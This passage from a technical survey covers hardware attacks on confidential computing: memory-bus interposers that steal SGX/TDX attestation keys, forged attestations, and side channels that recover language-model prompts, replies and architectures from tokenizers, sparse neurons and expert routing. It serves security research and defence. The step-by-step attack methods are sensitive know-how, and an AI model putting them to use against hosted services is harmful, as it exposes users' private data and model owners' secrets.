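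AMD responded with ciphertext hiding on its newer processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that the memory controller now gives a guest's ciphertext only to that guest. The guest can refuse to start without this feature, and its user can check whether it is active in the attestation report. The leak remains on older processors, or if the cloud company leaves the feature off.

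Intel's servers already had a similar restriction, so a hypervisor could not collect ciphertext from SGX or TDX by reading memory. But both companies enforce these restrictions at the memory controller, inside the processor. The encryption is still deterministic, and the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus outside the processor. *CipherGuard*, which proposes a compiler-based defence, warned in early 2025 that an attacker who taps the bus could threaten any TEE that uses deterministic encryption.

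### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University confirmed this later the same year. Their attack, WireTap, targeted SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, using a passive interposer, which records signals without changing them. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers slowed the bus traffic so they could record it, flushed the cache to force data out to memory, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

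With the key, the researchers could forge attestations, which they tested on several blockchain networks that rely on SGX. Phala and Secret use enclaves to run contracts on private data, and Crust uses them for storage. On Phala and Secret, they obtained the keys that protect contract data across the whole network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that they obtained Secret's key by joining its test network with a forged attestation.

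Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, appeared at about the same time but works differently. Its interposer changes address signals on their way to a DDR4 module, so that a protected address leads to a location the attacker controls. The attacker can save a block of ciphertext and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old block normally, because without version numbers it can't detect that the data is out of date.

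The same KU Leuven group had created duplicate addresses in an earlier attack, BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded by adding checks at startup. The new interposer passes every signal unchanged at startup, so the firmware's check finds no duplicate addresses. The attacker then activates the interposer while the machine is running. KU Leuven puts its cost at less than 50 euros.

Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory. According to their conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they also extracted the key on which trust in SGX attestation depends and forged attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack replays ciphertext instead of recognising repeated values, but it too exploits Intel's decision to drop version numbers, which would have exposed the replay.

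### TEE.fail

Neither attack covered DDR5, so the WireTap team extended their attack to DDR5 in TEE.fail. They built the interposer from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the signals with outdated analysers not designed for DDR5.

The attackers had to move the data to the one memory channel they could see and then find the right moment in the recording. To do the latter, they used their control of the operating system to stop the enclave at chosen points, with a controlled-channel attack like that of Xu and colleagues.

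On fully updated Intel machines, the researchers extracted a key that attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on. Intel's attestation service rated the machines "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. According to the forum post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

Secret was again an example of an attack that doesn't need an attestation key. Chuang and colleagues recovered a private key directly from one of the network's enclaves and used it to obtain the master key that all of Secret's validators share. Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have prevented this.

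On AMD's Zen 5, the attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding on. The keys belonged to the program in the guest and were not the ones AMD's hardware uses to sign attestations. The AMD result therefore shows that a physical attacker can steal a guest's secrets, while the Intel result also undermines attestation.

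| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Targets | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX on third-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP on Zen 5 |
| Interposer | records data | redirects addresses | records data |
| Cost | similar to TEE.fail | under 50 euros | under $1,000 |
| Method | ciphertext dictionary | replay and access through false addresses | ciphertext dictionary |
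| Main result | SGX attestation key | SGX provisioning key, forged SEV-SNP reports | SGX and TDX attestation key, signing keys from an SEV-SNP guest |

The two dictionary attacks work best on small secrets that a program handles in a predictable way, such as the digits of a key. They can't decrypt arbitrary memory. A long random value that appears on the bus only once stays confidential, and so does anything the processor keeps in its caches. Other data is at risk mainly from what an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key.

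### Forged attestation

Intel's attestation is a chain of signatures. Intel certifies a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) for each machine. An Intel enclave uses that key to certify an attestation key, which belongs to a second Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave. The Quoting Enclave signs "quotes", which identify the running code to a remote user. The user checks each signature back to Intel.

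An attacker with a stolen PCK can create an attestation key, certify it with the PCK, and sign any quote on any computer. Chuang and colleagues produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate". They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles Ethereum blocks inside TDX machines, could read confidential settings and trade ahead of users without being noticed. According to the forum post, they used a test instance for this.

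The demonstration most relevant to AI involved Nvidia's protected GPUs. Phala's dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX machines, can combine TDX attestation with attestation of an Nvidia GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the TDX attestation and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this for a system that hosts data-analysis notebooks and for a user interface to a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

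The attack works without breaking the GPU. The GPU's attestation shows that a genuine protected GPU exists, but the user relies on the confidential virtual machine to connect to that GPU and send data only there. If the virtual machine's attestation is false, the user may be sending prompts to an ordinary server whose operator can read them. A false attestation could also lead a model's owner to release its weights to an unprotected machine.

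A tap on one machine can therefore undermine trust in others. Extracting one PCK does not reveal any other processor's keys, but many services accept any machine with a valid Intel signature, so their users can no longer be sure that a quote comes from protected hardware. A service could reject the stolen key's certificate if somebody noticed the theft, but a passive interposer leaves few signs. The damage is greater in a network like Secret, where all machines share a master key, because one false or compromised member can expose data that honest members process on machines nobody has tampered with.

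### What could stop it

The direct fix is to make the encryption non-deterministic again. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so this would require new hardware. It would also bring back the problem of storing and checking version numbers for up to a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues leave this to further research and expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

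Programmers can vary the data themselves. Intel's technical paper suggests adding random values to blocks that would otherwise repeat. For example, a program could store an 8-byte secret *v* as the pair

(*v* ⊕ *r*, *r*),

with a new random 8-byte number *r* at every write. The pair fills a 16-byte block, and each value of *v* now has 2<sup>64</sup> possible ciphertexts. This doubles the storage. If the program chose *r* once and kept it, each value of *v* would again have a single ciphertext, and the attacker could build a dictionary as before.

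Applying this to a whole program slows it considerably. *CipherGuard* reports that the most efficient version of *Cipherfix*, which masks secret data in existing programs, slowed them by an average factor of 2.4 to 16.8. That might be acceptable for a short signing operation, but probably not for a large model that writes huge amounts of data. Developers also have to find every secret value that needs masking.

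Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against Battering RAM. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 models, and it stores a short authentication tag with each cache line. The tag depends on the ciphertext and the address, which helps detect data that an attacker has moved from one address to another. The mode does not protect against a passive interposer, because the ciphertext remains deterministic. Intel also states in its comparison that the mode offers no protection against physical replay.

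Networks can also restrict which machines they admit. The WireTap team recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted members, and some now require evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre. Intel suggests that platform owners prove which machines they control. Flashbots, which runs BuilderNet, reports that Intel has announced a scheme for this called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

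### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection AES-XTS offers and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Intel kept this position in its announcement about TEE.fail. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

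Intel explains the weakness more openly in its later documents but doesn't remove it. The technical paper, published in November 2025 and revised in April 2026, describes ciphertext dictionaries and how programmers can make them harder to build. The support article from June 2026 lists AES-XTS as the basis for large enclaves on Xeon 6 and the newer Xeon 6+. It calls their memory "integrity-protected" but doesn't mention that, by default, this protection covers only software attacks.

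The companies have a reasonable case. Intel disclosed the limits of its encryption in 2021, four years before WireTap, and customers got far more protected memory in exchange for those limits. An attacker needs access to the motherboard and control of the host's software, and a large cloud company can guard its buildings and limit who handles its servers. Intel's and AMD's protections still cover the main threat for customers who worry mostly about a hacked hypervisor or a curious remote administrator.

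But many customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the company that owns the machine, and that company has the physical access and the software control. Attestation doesn't help, because an Intel or AMD signature doesn't show who can open the server. In a network that anyone can join, the machine's operator may be the attacker.

Companies have often blurred this limit in public claims about the technology, and an Ars Technica article from October 2025, mirrored by wombatech (2025), collected several examples. Cloudflare says that AMD's memory encryption protects data if somebody steals a server, which is consistent with the documented limits because a thief who sees the ciphertext only once can't build a dictionary. Meta, however, describes TEEs as protection against the infrastructure's owner and "anyone else with physical access to the hardware", and Anthropic has written that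 an enclave for confidential chats "includes protections against physical attacks". On the servers these researchers tested, Meta's statement is false, and Anthropic's is true only of attacks weaker than the ones the researchers used.

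## What these attacks reveal about users' inputs to a model

A prompt leaks through memory addresses wherever the serving program chooses an address based on the prompt's contents. Most of a language model's arithmetic does not leak this way. An ordinary "dense" model reads all its weights in the same order for every token, so a medical question and a cooking question with the same number of tokens produce the same trace. The leaks come from the lookups before and after this arithmetic, and from designs that save time by skipping part of it.

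### Where the text determines the address

Producing a reply to a prompt can involve five such steps. The tokenizer looks up fragments of the text in a table to find their token numbers. The model then uses each token number to select a row of the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers representing each token. In later layers, some servers skip the weights of neurons that contribute nothing for the current token. Many recent models also contain groups of weights called "experts" and use only a few of these groups for each token. Finally, the detokenizer looks up the text for each new token number.

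A hostile host can see different things depending on which processor performs the step. The page and cache attacks described so far work on the server's main processor, where the tokenizer and detokenizer normally run even if a graphics processor does the rest. The other three steps are exposed to these attacks only if the main processor runs them.

### How a hash table spells out a prompt

Hornetz and colleagues attacked the tokenizer of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, inside a TDX guest. The tokenizer stores its vocabulary in a hash table like Hunspell's, with a public hash function and a chain of entries for each position, or bucket. When it looks up a fragment of text, it stops at the matching entry, so the last entry it reads is normally the fragment's.

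In one of the researchers' examples, the program looks up "Hello" in bucket 2,813, where the chain starts with "PAINT", followed by "Hello". The attacker sees an access to the page that holds "PAINT" and then one to the page that holds "Hello". The cache lines on the second page narrow the candidates to "Hello" and the neighbouring entry "fection". But "fection" is in bucket 1,712, and a search of that bucket would not have read "PAINT", so the fragment must be "Hello".

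If the program reads only one entry, the attacker has no earlier entry to help choose between candidates. The researchers then pick the candidate closest to the start of the page, which is right in most cases. They also watch a page that the program visits after every lookup, so they can tell where one lookup ends and the next begins.

The tokenizer looks up far more fragments than it finally uses, because it tests many ways of joining neighbouring pieces. For a prompt that began "Please reverse", llama.cpp also looked up "lea", "rever" and dozens of others. When a fragment isn't in the vocabulary, the program reads the chain to its end, and the attacker wrongly records the last entry. These extra and wrong entries make that part of the trace hard to read. Once the program has decided how to split the text, however, it looks up the final tokens again to get their numbers, so the trace also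 includes an uninterrupted run of correct tokens that spells out the prompt. With Google's Gemma 3, there is one such run for each line of the prompt.

### Finding the table in encrypted memory

The attacker first has to locate the entries. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the table has 128,256 entries on 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page. The attacker can learn from the public program which entries share a page and where they are within it. The guest's operating system scatters the pages over its memory but doesn't change their contents, so locating one entry on each page is enough to locate all of them.

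To find the page that holds a token *t*, the attacker sends the server three prompts:

- *t* repeated about 10 times
- *t* repeated about 20 times
- a different token repeated about 10 times

The attacker first narrows the search by watching 2 MB regions with SEPTrace, the researchers' page-tracking method. The right page receives about twice as many visits during the second prompt as during the first, and none during the third. Usually about three pages fit this pattern, and the attacker identifies the right one by the order in which the program visits them.

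This took about 10 seconds per page and found the pages with almost perfect accuracy. The whole table took

2,175 × 10 s ≈ 6 hours

and about 4,000 prompts. Hornetz and colleagues describe a way to test 50 tokens at once, which would reduce this to about 120 prompts. The resulting map works for every user's prompts until the server process ends.

This step requires the attacker to send prompts to the server. That is easy if the service is open to the public, because the host can sign up. It is harder if the virtual machine accepts requests from only one customer.

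### Recovering text from a single trace

Using the map, Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions from a public collection, and the server processed each question only once. They joined the recovered fragments into one string and had GPT-5 nano, a small commercial language model, pick out the original prompt.

They scored each result by its similarity to the original,

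1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|),

where *P* is the prompt, *P*′ is the recovered text, and *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. For example, one of the attack's typical errors turned "Rosewood Ave." into "Rosewood Ave/". That is one wrong character out of 13, so the similarity is 1 − 1/13, or about 92%.

In a second test, they generated 500 fictitious customer profiles, each with a name, address, email address, US Social Security number and credit card details. They counted an item as stolen only if it appeared without error in the attack's raw output, which no language model had cleaned up.

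| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 128,256 | 262,144 |
| Questions: mean similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions less than 50% similar, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a question under attack | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles: Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles: card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

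Longer items such as addresses were harder to recover exactly, but most errors were as minor as the one in "Rosewood Ave/". The researchers therefore regard the profile results as lower bounds, which seems right for addresses and card numbers. But a three-digit security code could appear in the raw output by chance, for instance within the card number, so the figures for longer items are better evidence.

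The figures for questions measure the combined result of the attack and GPT-5 nano's clean-up. GPT-5 nano may have repaired some errors and introduced others, and the results don't show how often it did either. The profile test avoids this problem, and its results are just as worrying.

### What the tokenizer experiment did not test

The server in these experiments was simpler than a commercial one. It ran in a virtual machine with one virtual processor and 8 GB of memory, and it used small versions of the two models, with about a billion weights each. The same processor did the tokenizing and the inference. Both tests assumed that the attacker had already found the table.

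Hornetz and colleagues argue that the attack would still work if a graphics processor did the inference, because the tokenizer would finish its lookups on the main processor before the graphics processor received anything. They did not test this. The argument is convincing about the source of the leak, since moving the model doesn't change how the tokenizer uses its table. But a large service might tokenize several users' prompts at once on different processor cores. The attacker would then have to separate the users' lookups, and nobody has measured how well that works.

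The attacker needs the vocabulary but not the model's weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so encrypting the adapted weights doesn't protect users' prompts. A private vocabulary built from scratch would stop the attack in its present form, though the researchers consider such cases rare.

### Neurons that the server skips

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered both prompts and replies from a TDX guest without observing the tokenizer. It exploited an optimisation in PowerInfer, a model server that avoids reading weights it doesn't need.

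In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward network calculates a number *a<sub>i</sub>* for each of several thousand neurons. It multiplies this number by the neuron's list of output weights *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the results:

*y* = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*.

Some models set *a<sub>i</sub>* to zero whenever it would be negative. A neuron whose *a<sub>i</sub>* is zero adds nothing to the sum, so PowerInfer doesn't read its weights. In the models of this type that the researchers examined, the average neuron was active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens. Which neurons are active depends on the token, so the addresses the server reads depend on it too.

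Pages are small enough to reveal whether a single neuron was active. In most of the models tested, a neuron has 4,096 output weights of 2 bytes each, which fill 8,192 bytes, or two pages. If the host blocks one of these pages, it can learn from a page fault that the neuron was active. Unlike the attack on the tokenizer, this attack requires no cache measurements.

The attacker also doesn't need to send any prompts. The guest loads the model from a virtual disk that the host provides, so the host sees when the guest requests a particular part of the model file. The host then uses page faults to follow the data from a shared buffer to its final place in the guest's private memory.

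Watching every neuron would slow the server down, so Jo and colleagues watch up to 100 in the first layer. They choose these neurons in advance by running the model on about 135,000 tokens from Wikipedia. They start with the neuron whose activity is least predictable and keep adding the one that provides the most new information. In theory, 15 neurons could distinguish 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 tokens, just enough for the smallest vocabulary tested, which has 32,000. In practice, more are needed because many neurons are rarely active and some tokens produce the same pattern.

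### From active neurons to words

The host's log contains one pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token. The attackers use their own copy of the model to turn these patterns into text, one token at a time. For each token, they use the model to rank the candidates by likelihood, given the text recovered so far. Starting with the most likely, they calculate which of the watched neurons each candidate would activate, and accept the first candidate that matches the log.

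Suppose the attackers have recovered "My doctor prescribed" and the model's top three candidates for the next token are "me", "a" and "insulin". If "me" and "a" would activate neurons that stayed inactive in the log, and the pattern for "insulin" matches the log exactly, the attackers add "insulin" to the text and move on to the next token. They can also recover an unlikely word, but it takes longer, and they will choose the wrong word if a likelier one produces the same pattern.

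Jo and colleagues tested this on five models with about 6.7 to 8 billion weights, using 100 prompts from each of five collections, including airline reviews, medical questions and legal cases. They measured accuracy with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short sequences of tokens two texts share. With 100 neurons, the score was above 0.95 for every model and collection.

The errors are rare but can be misleading, because the method is biased toward likely words and a wrong guess often fits the sentence. When the researchers watched only 40 neurons in one of the models, "19 April 1984" came out as "19 April 2001", and with 30 neurons in another, "November" became "September". Names and dates recovered from too few neurons are therefore less reliable than the fluent text around them suggests.

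Watching 15 to 100 neurons made the server 3.7% to 7.2% slower, depending on the model. Watching all the neurons in the first layer made it 33% to 114% slower. The guest had 16 virtual processors that shared the work, so this experiment was closer to a real server's setup than the tokenizer experiment was.

### When the neuron attack fails

The attack works only if the main processor runs at least part of the model and skips inactive neurons there. The researchers argue that this setup is realistic because running a model on a protected main processor can be cheaper than renting a protected graphics processor. Two of their five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, rarely produce values of exactly zero, so for these the researchers modified the server to discard the smaller half of the values in each layer. The results for these two models therefore apply only to servers with a similar modification.

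Some servers keep the most active neurons on a graphics processor and leave the rest to the main processor. To simulate this setup, Jo and colleagues hid the most active half of the neurons in each layer from the attacker. Three models still leaked everything, with a BLEU score of 1 from 50 neurons. Nvidia's Nemotron reached 0.90 with 400 neurons, but Meta's OPT reached only 0.03, because the neurons that best distinguish its tokens are among the most active.

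The attackers also need the weights of the model, or at least of the public model on which it is based. To test whether private changes to a model would protect users, the researchers added LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. The attackers had only the original model, without the adapters. For four of the models, the score was still at least 0.98 with 200 neurons, and for OPT it was 0.91 with 400. These adapters were small and changed only the attention layers, so the result doesn't cover a model that a company has retrained extensively.

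### Which experts a token uses

Skipping neurons is an optional optimisation, but in a mixture-of-experts model the choice of weights is part of the design. A small network called a router scores the experts in each layer for every token, and only those with the highest scores do any work. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in each such layer and uses 6 of them per token. It can therefore choose from

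64! / (6! × 58!) ≈ 75 million

different sets in a single layer, and it has 26 such layers. The router doesn't use all these sets equally, but the choices still contain a lot of information about the token.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the text an attacker can learn from these choices. The server processes all the tokens of a prompt together and runs each expert once for all the tokens assigned to it, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert received. But the server generates the reply one token at a time, which exposes the set of experts for every token.

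For prompts, the researchers therefore tried to infer particular facts rather than recover the whole text. They trained a classifier on 8,000 synthetic health records and tested whether it could identify which of 116 illnesses a new record mentioned. Their headline success rate of 99.8% is for short records that follow a fixed template. When the patients' descriptions had no fixed form and the researchers recorded the experts' loads directly, the success rate for DeepSeek-V2 Lite was 56.5% on short texts and 68.8% on long ones. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. For a small model with four experts per layer, the rate on short free-form texts was only 9.5%.

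Researchers recovered 92.8% of the tokens in a model's replies when it ran on a CPU and 82.5% when it ran on a GPU. Many of the wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home" for "house". A classifier trained only on general texts identified 79.3% of the tokens in medical replies, while one trained on medical texts identified 91.5%.

None of these experiments involved a TEE. The attacker was an ordinary program on the same machine as the model. When the model ran on a CPU, the attacker followed its reply by moving a page of each expert out of memory and later timing how long it took to read the page again. This method requires the attacker and the victim to share the memory that holds the model, so it wouldn't work against a confidential virtual machine, which doesn't share its private memory with the host.

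The host could use a simpler method, however, if the model ran on the main processor. An expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 8.65 million weights, which fill more than 4,000 pages at 2 bytes per weight, so the host could block one page of each expert and learn from the page faults which experts the guest used. This should be more reliable than Ding and colleagues' attack, whose accuracy in identifying experts fell from 99.2% to 81.4% when three other programs were using the same model. Nobody appears to have tested this method on a confidential virtual machine.

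The results for graphics processors are less transferable because the researchers used an Nvidia A6000, which lacks the protection that Nvidia introduced with the H100. Their attacker ran its own program on the same card and relied on Nvidia's performance counters and a shared cache of address translations. The experiments don't show whether a hostile host could do either on a protected card.

### Embeddings and detokenizers

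Lookups in the embedding table reveal tokens directly, because the token number is the row number. Jo and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Gao and colleagues, in which a program on the same machine used the cache to observe these lookups and recovered both prompts and replies. That attack, too, was outside any TEE. Inside a TEE, page faults might be enough to reveal the tokens. In a model like Llama 2, each token's row holds 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each and so fills two pages, which means a host that knows where the table is could identify the token from the page number alone. Jo and colleagues excluded this leak from their experiment by assuming that the developer had already closed it.

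The detokenizer exposes the model's replies. In llama.cpp, it uses the token number as an index into an array with 40 bytes per entry. Hornetz and colleagues point out that the cache lines can identify the entry exactly, even though an entry is smaller than a line. If the array starts at the beginning of a line, the first eight entries occupy the following lines:

| Entry | Bytes | Cache lines |
|---:|---:|---|
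| 0 | 0–39 | 0 |
| 1 | 40–79 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 80–119 | 1 |
| 3 | 120–159 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 160–199 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 200–239 | 3 |
| 6 | 240–279 | 3 and 4 |
| 7 | 280–319 | 4 |

No two entries have the same combination, and the pattern then repeats five lines further on. This works only if the program reads both ends of the entry and the attacker observes both lines. Hornetz and colleagues did not try it in practice.

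*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on detokenizers, but on ordinary desktop and laptop computers. The attacker is an unprivileged program running on the same processor core as the model server. It watches the tokenizer's program code, which the operating system shares between processes, to detect when the server starts to decode a token. It then uses Prime+Probe to see which parts of the core's smallest cache the token lookup disturbs.

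Many tokens disturb the same parts of the cache, so a single measurement doesn't identify the token. The researchers group similar measurements, give each group a symbol, and train a language model to translate the symbol sequences into text. They report that the recovered replies were accurate in meaning, including replies from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers.

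An attacker outside a confidential virtual machine would not have access to the shared program code. But a hostile host could use page faults to learn when the detokenizer runs, and it could replace Prime+Probe with cache probes that respond to a single cache line, which Hornetz and colleagues developed for TDX. The host would therefore start with a much clearer signal than the attacker in this experiment had.

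The table below lists the steps in the order in which a prompt passes through them.

| Step | Attack | Tested in a TEE | What the attackers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Hornetz and colleagues | yes, TDX | prompts |
| Embedding table | Gao and colleagues | no | prompts and replies |
| Skipped neurons | Jo and colleagues | yes, TDX | prompts and replies |
| Choice of experts | Ding and colleagues | no | facts from prompts, most of the words in replies |
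| Detokenizer | Weiss and colleagues | no | meaning of replies |

### Can developers close these leaks?

Hornetz and colleagues told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about their attack in November 2025. The attack doesn't break any promise Intel made for TDX, because Intel leaves defending against such side channels to developers. AMD likewise excludes page monitoring from SEV-SNP's protections. On the project's website, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that their probes depend on features of Intel's processors, but that other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's virtual machines.

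For the tokenizer, developers can realistically do what Intel asks. The leak is in one small table, and Hornetz and colleagues found that an oblivious replacement still needs only microseconds per token, which is little compared with the time the model takes to answer. The detokenizer's array is also small and easy to find. Much of the software for running models locally uses either llama.cpp's or Hugging Face's tokenizer library, so changing these two could protect many services. But most users of these libraries trust their own operating system and would get a slower tokenizer without much benefit. The maintainers may prefer to make the protection optional, and developers of confidential services would then have to know that they need it.

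Finding the leaks is harder. Hornetz and colleagues have published their tracing tool, which can record the memory accesses of an unmodified TDX guest. But it runs in the host's kernel, so a cloud customer who rents only the guest can't use it there. The customer would need a separate TDX machine and someone who can interpret the traces.

Developers have much less control over leaks that come from the model's design. They can switch off the skipping of neurons, but Jo and colleagues report that this optimisation can make a model up to twice as fast. To hide the choice of experts in DeepSeek-V2 Lite by running all of them for every token, a server would have to do

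64 / 6 ≈ 10.7 times

as much work in those layers, which would defeat the purpose of having experts. Running the whole model on a protected graphics processor would take both leaks out of reach of page faults, at the price of more expensive hardware, but it would leave the tokenizer and detokenizer where they are.

Intel's and AMD's division of responsibility therefore suits a company that writes its own model server and employs people who understand side channels. It works much less well for customers who move existing software into a confidential virtual machine, because unmodified llama.cpp and PowerInfer are vulnerable to the attacks on TDX described here.

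## What these attacks reveal about model weights

Memory addresses reveal much less about a model's weights than about its users' text. A tokenizer leaks a prompt because the text determines which table entries the program reads. The processor only multiplies and adds most weights, so their values don't affect which addresses the program reads.

An attacker may want a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), the positions of its zero weights, the values of its weights, or the key that decrypts the file in which the owner delivers them. Researchers have recovered architectures from SGX enclaves with high accuracy, but exact weight values only from small networks. An attacker who obtained the decryption key would get the architecture and all the weights at once.

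### A dense layer

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and one 2-byte weight for each pair. It fills

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 33,554,432 bytes = 32 MiB,

or 8,192 pages. For every token, an ordinary program reads all these weights in a fixed order. If the owner replaced each weight with a different number, the host would still record the same 8,192 pages in the same order. The trace *T* is therefore the same for all possible weights *W* of this size, so

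Pr(*W* | *T*) = Pr(*W*),

and an attacker with a perfect trace knows no more about the values than before. Watching cache lines or counting instructions doesn't help, because those don't depend on the values either. If a protected graphics processor runs the model, the host sees even less, because the weights sit in memory inside the processor's package.

An attacker can still learn the layer's size from the trace. If they know that each weight takes 2 bytes, they can calculate that the layer has 16,777,216 weights. A layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs would have the same number of weights, but its inputs would fill one page instead of two, so the attacker can tell the two shapes apart.

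### Recovering the architecture

An attacker can apply the same reasoning to a whole network. Each layer writes its outputs to memory and the next layer reads them back, so the attacker can see where one layer ends and the next begins. The amount of data read and written then limits the possible shapes of each layer.

The first layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, is a good example. It slides square filters across an image that is 227 pixels wide and has three colour values per pixel. The layer has 34,848 weights, leaving aside a few extra constants, and produces 290,400 outputs. If there are *C* filters, each *F* pixels wide, and the program moves them *s* pixels at a time, then

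3*F*<sup>2</sup>*C* = 34,848 and ((227 − *F*)/*s* + 1)<sup>2</sup> × *C* = 290,400.

Six pairs of whole numbers *F* and *C* satisfy the first equation, but only two of them also give a whole number for *s*. One is 96 filters that are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. The other is 2,904 filters that are 2 pixels wide and move 25 pixels at a time. The second would skip most of the image, so the attacker would correctly choose 96 filters. In practice, programs often add a border of zeros around the image, which leaves more candidates.

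The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that in 2018 Hua, Zhang and Suh used off-chip memory accesses to narrow AlexNet's structure to 24 candidates, few enough to train and compare. They also reconstructed SqueezeNet, a smaller image network. According to *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Hua's team took the measurements through a hardware Trojan, a spying circuit they had added themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well an outsider could tap a finished product.

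Later attacks extended this to other hardware. DeepSniffer (2020) inferred the layers of networks on graphics processors from signals such as the amount of memory traffic. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) targeted chips that reuse data internally, where different layers can produce the same memory traffic. *Hermes Attack* (2020) went beyond the architecture and, according to its subtitle, stole models "with lossless inference accuracy". It intercepted traffic on PCIe, the link between the main processor and the graphics processor, which ordinary systems leave unencrypted. Nvidia's protected processors now encrypt this link, so an attacker can no longer read a model directly from the traffic.

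The best results from an enclave are those of Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) in *DNN Latency Sequencing*. They single-stepped neural networks inside SGX and measured how long each instruction took. A single measurement is not very informative, because many instructions take about equally long, but a series of measurements forms a pattern. They first identified which library function was running, then which blocks of code within it, and inferred the network's layers from the sequence.

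The attack recovered 97.3% of the architecture of randomly generated networks with the library Darknet, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. For Darknet, the sequence of functions was enough to identify the number and types of layers and several of their settings with 99.2% accuracy. Recovering the remaining settings required the finer traces and was 90.9% accurate on average. The attacker needs the exact version of the library and has to run the model repeatedly to average out noise, but doesn't need physical access or any prior knowledge of the model.

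The value of a stolen architecture depends on the model. Llama's architecture is public, and companies that adapt Llama usually keep it unchanged. A company with its own design may treat its architecture as a trade secret, but a competitor who learns it would still have to train the model. Park and colleagues point out that knowing the architecture also helps with other attacks, such as crafting inputs that the model misclassifies.

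### Where the zeros are

Developers often prune a trained model, which means shrinking it by setting unimportant weights to zero. Pruning saves time only if the program skips the zeros, and skipping them makes its memory accesses depend on where the zeros are.

Suppose 90% of the weights in the layer above are zero, at random positions, and the program skips any block that contains only zeros. A cache line holds 32 weights, and the probability that all of them are zero is

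0.9<sup>32</sup> ≈ 3.4%,

so an attacker who sees cache lines would notice about 18,000 missing lines out of 524,288. A page holds 2,048 weights, and the probability that they are all zero is about 10<sup>−94</sup>. A host that sees only pages would therefore learn nothing. It would learn a lot if the developers had pruned whole rows, because each row fills exactly two pages.

Many programs store a pruned layer as a list of the non-zero weights and their column numbers. The program reads the list in order, but it uses each column number to fetch the matching input, and the address of that input reveals the column. The 4,096 inputs fill 128 cache lines, so an attacker who sees which cache line each access touches can narrow each non-zero weight's position to a group of 32 columns. Someone tapping the memory bus would see almost none of these accesses, because the 8 KB of inputs fits in the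 cache.

Researchers have also used AMX, Intel's instructions for multiplying matrices, to infer how sparse a network's weights are, without physical access or a shared cache. But an attacker who knows which weights are zero still doesn't know the values, or even the signs, of the rest.

### From skipped outputs to weight ratios

Hua, Zhang and Suh got closer to the weight values by exploiting zero outputs, which their target didn't store. Whether an output is zero depends on both the input and the weights. *I Know What You See* (2018) notes that the method can recover weight values only if the attacker can observe which outputs are skipped. Skipped activations also revealed prompts in the attack by Jo and colleagues.

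Suppose an output is max(0, *wx* + *b*), where *x* is an input that the attacker chooses, *w* is a secret weight and *b* is a secret constant called the bias. The attacker varies *x* to find the value where the program starts or stops storing the output. If that value is 0.5, then 0.5*w* + *b* = 0, so *w*/*b* = −2. The attacker can find the value by binary search, halving the range at each step, and repeat the search for every weight.

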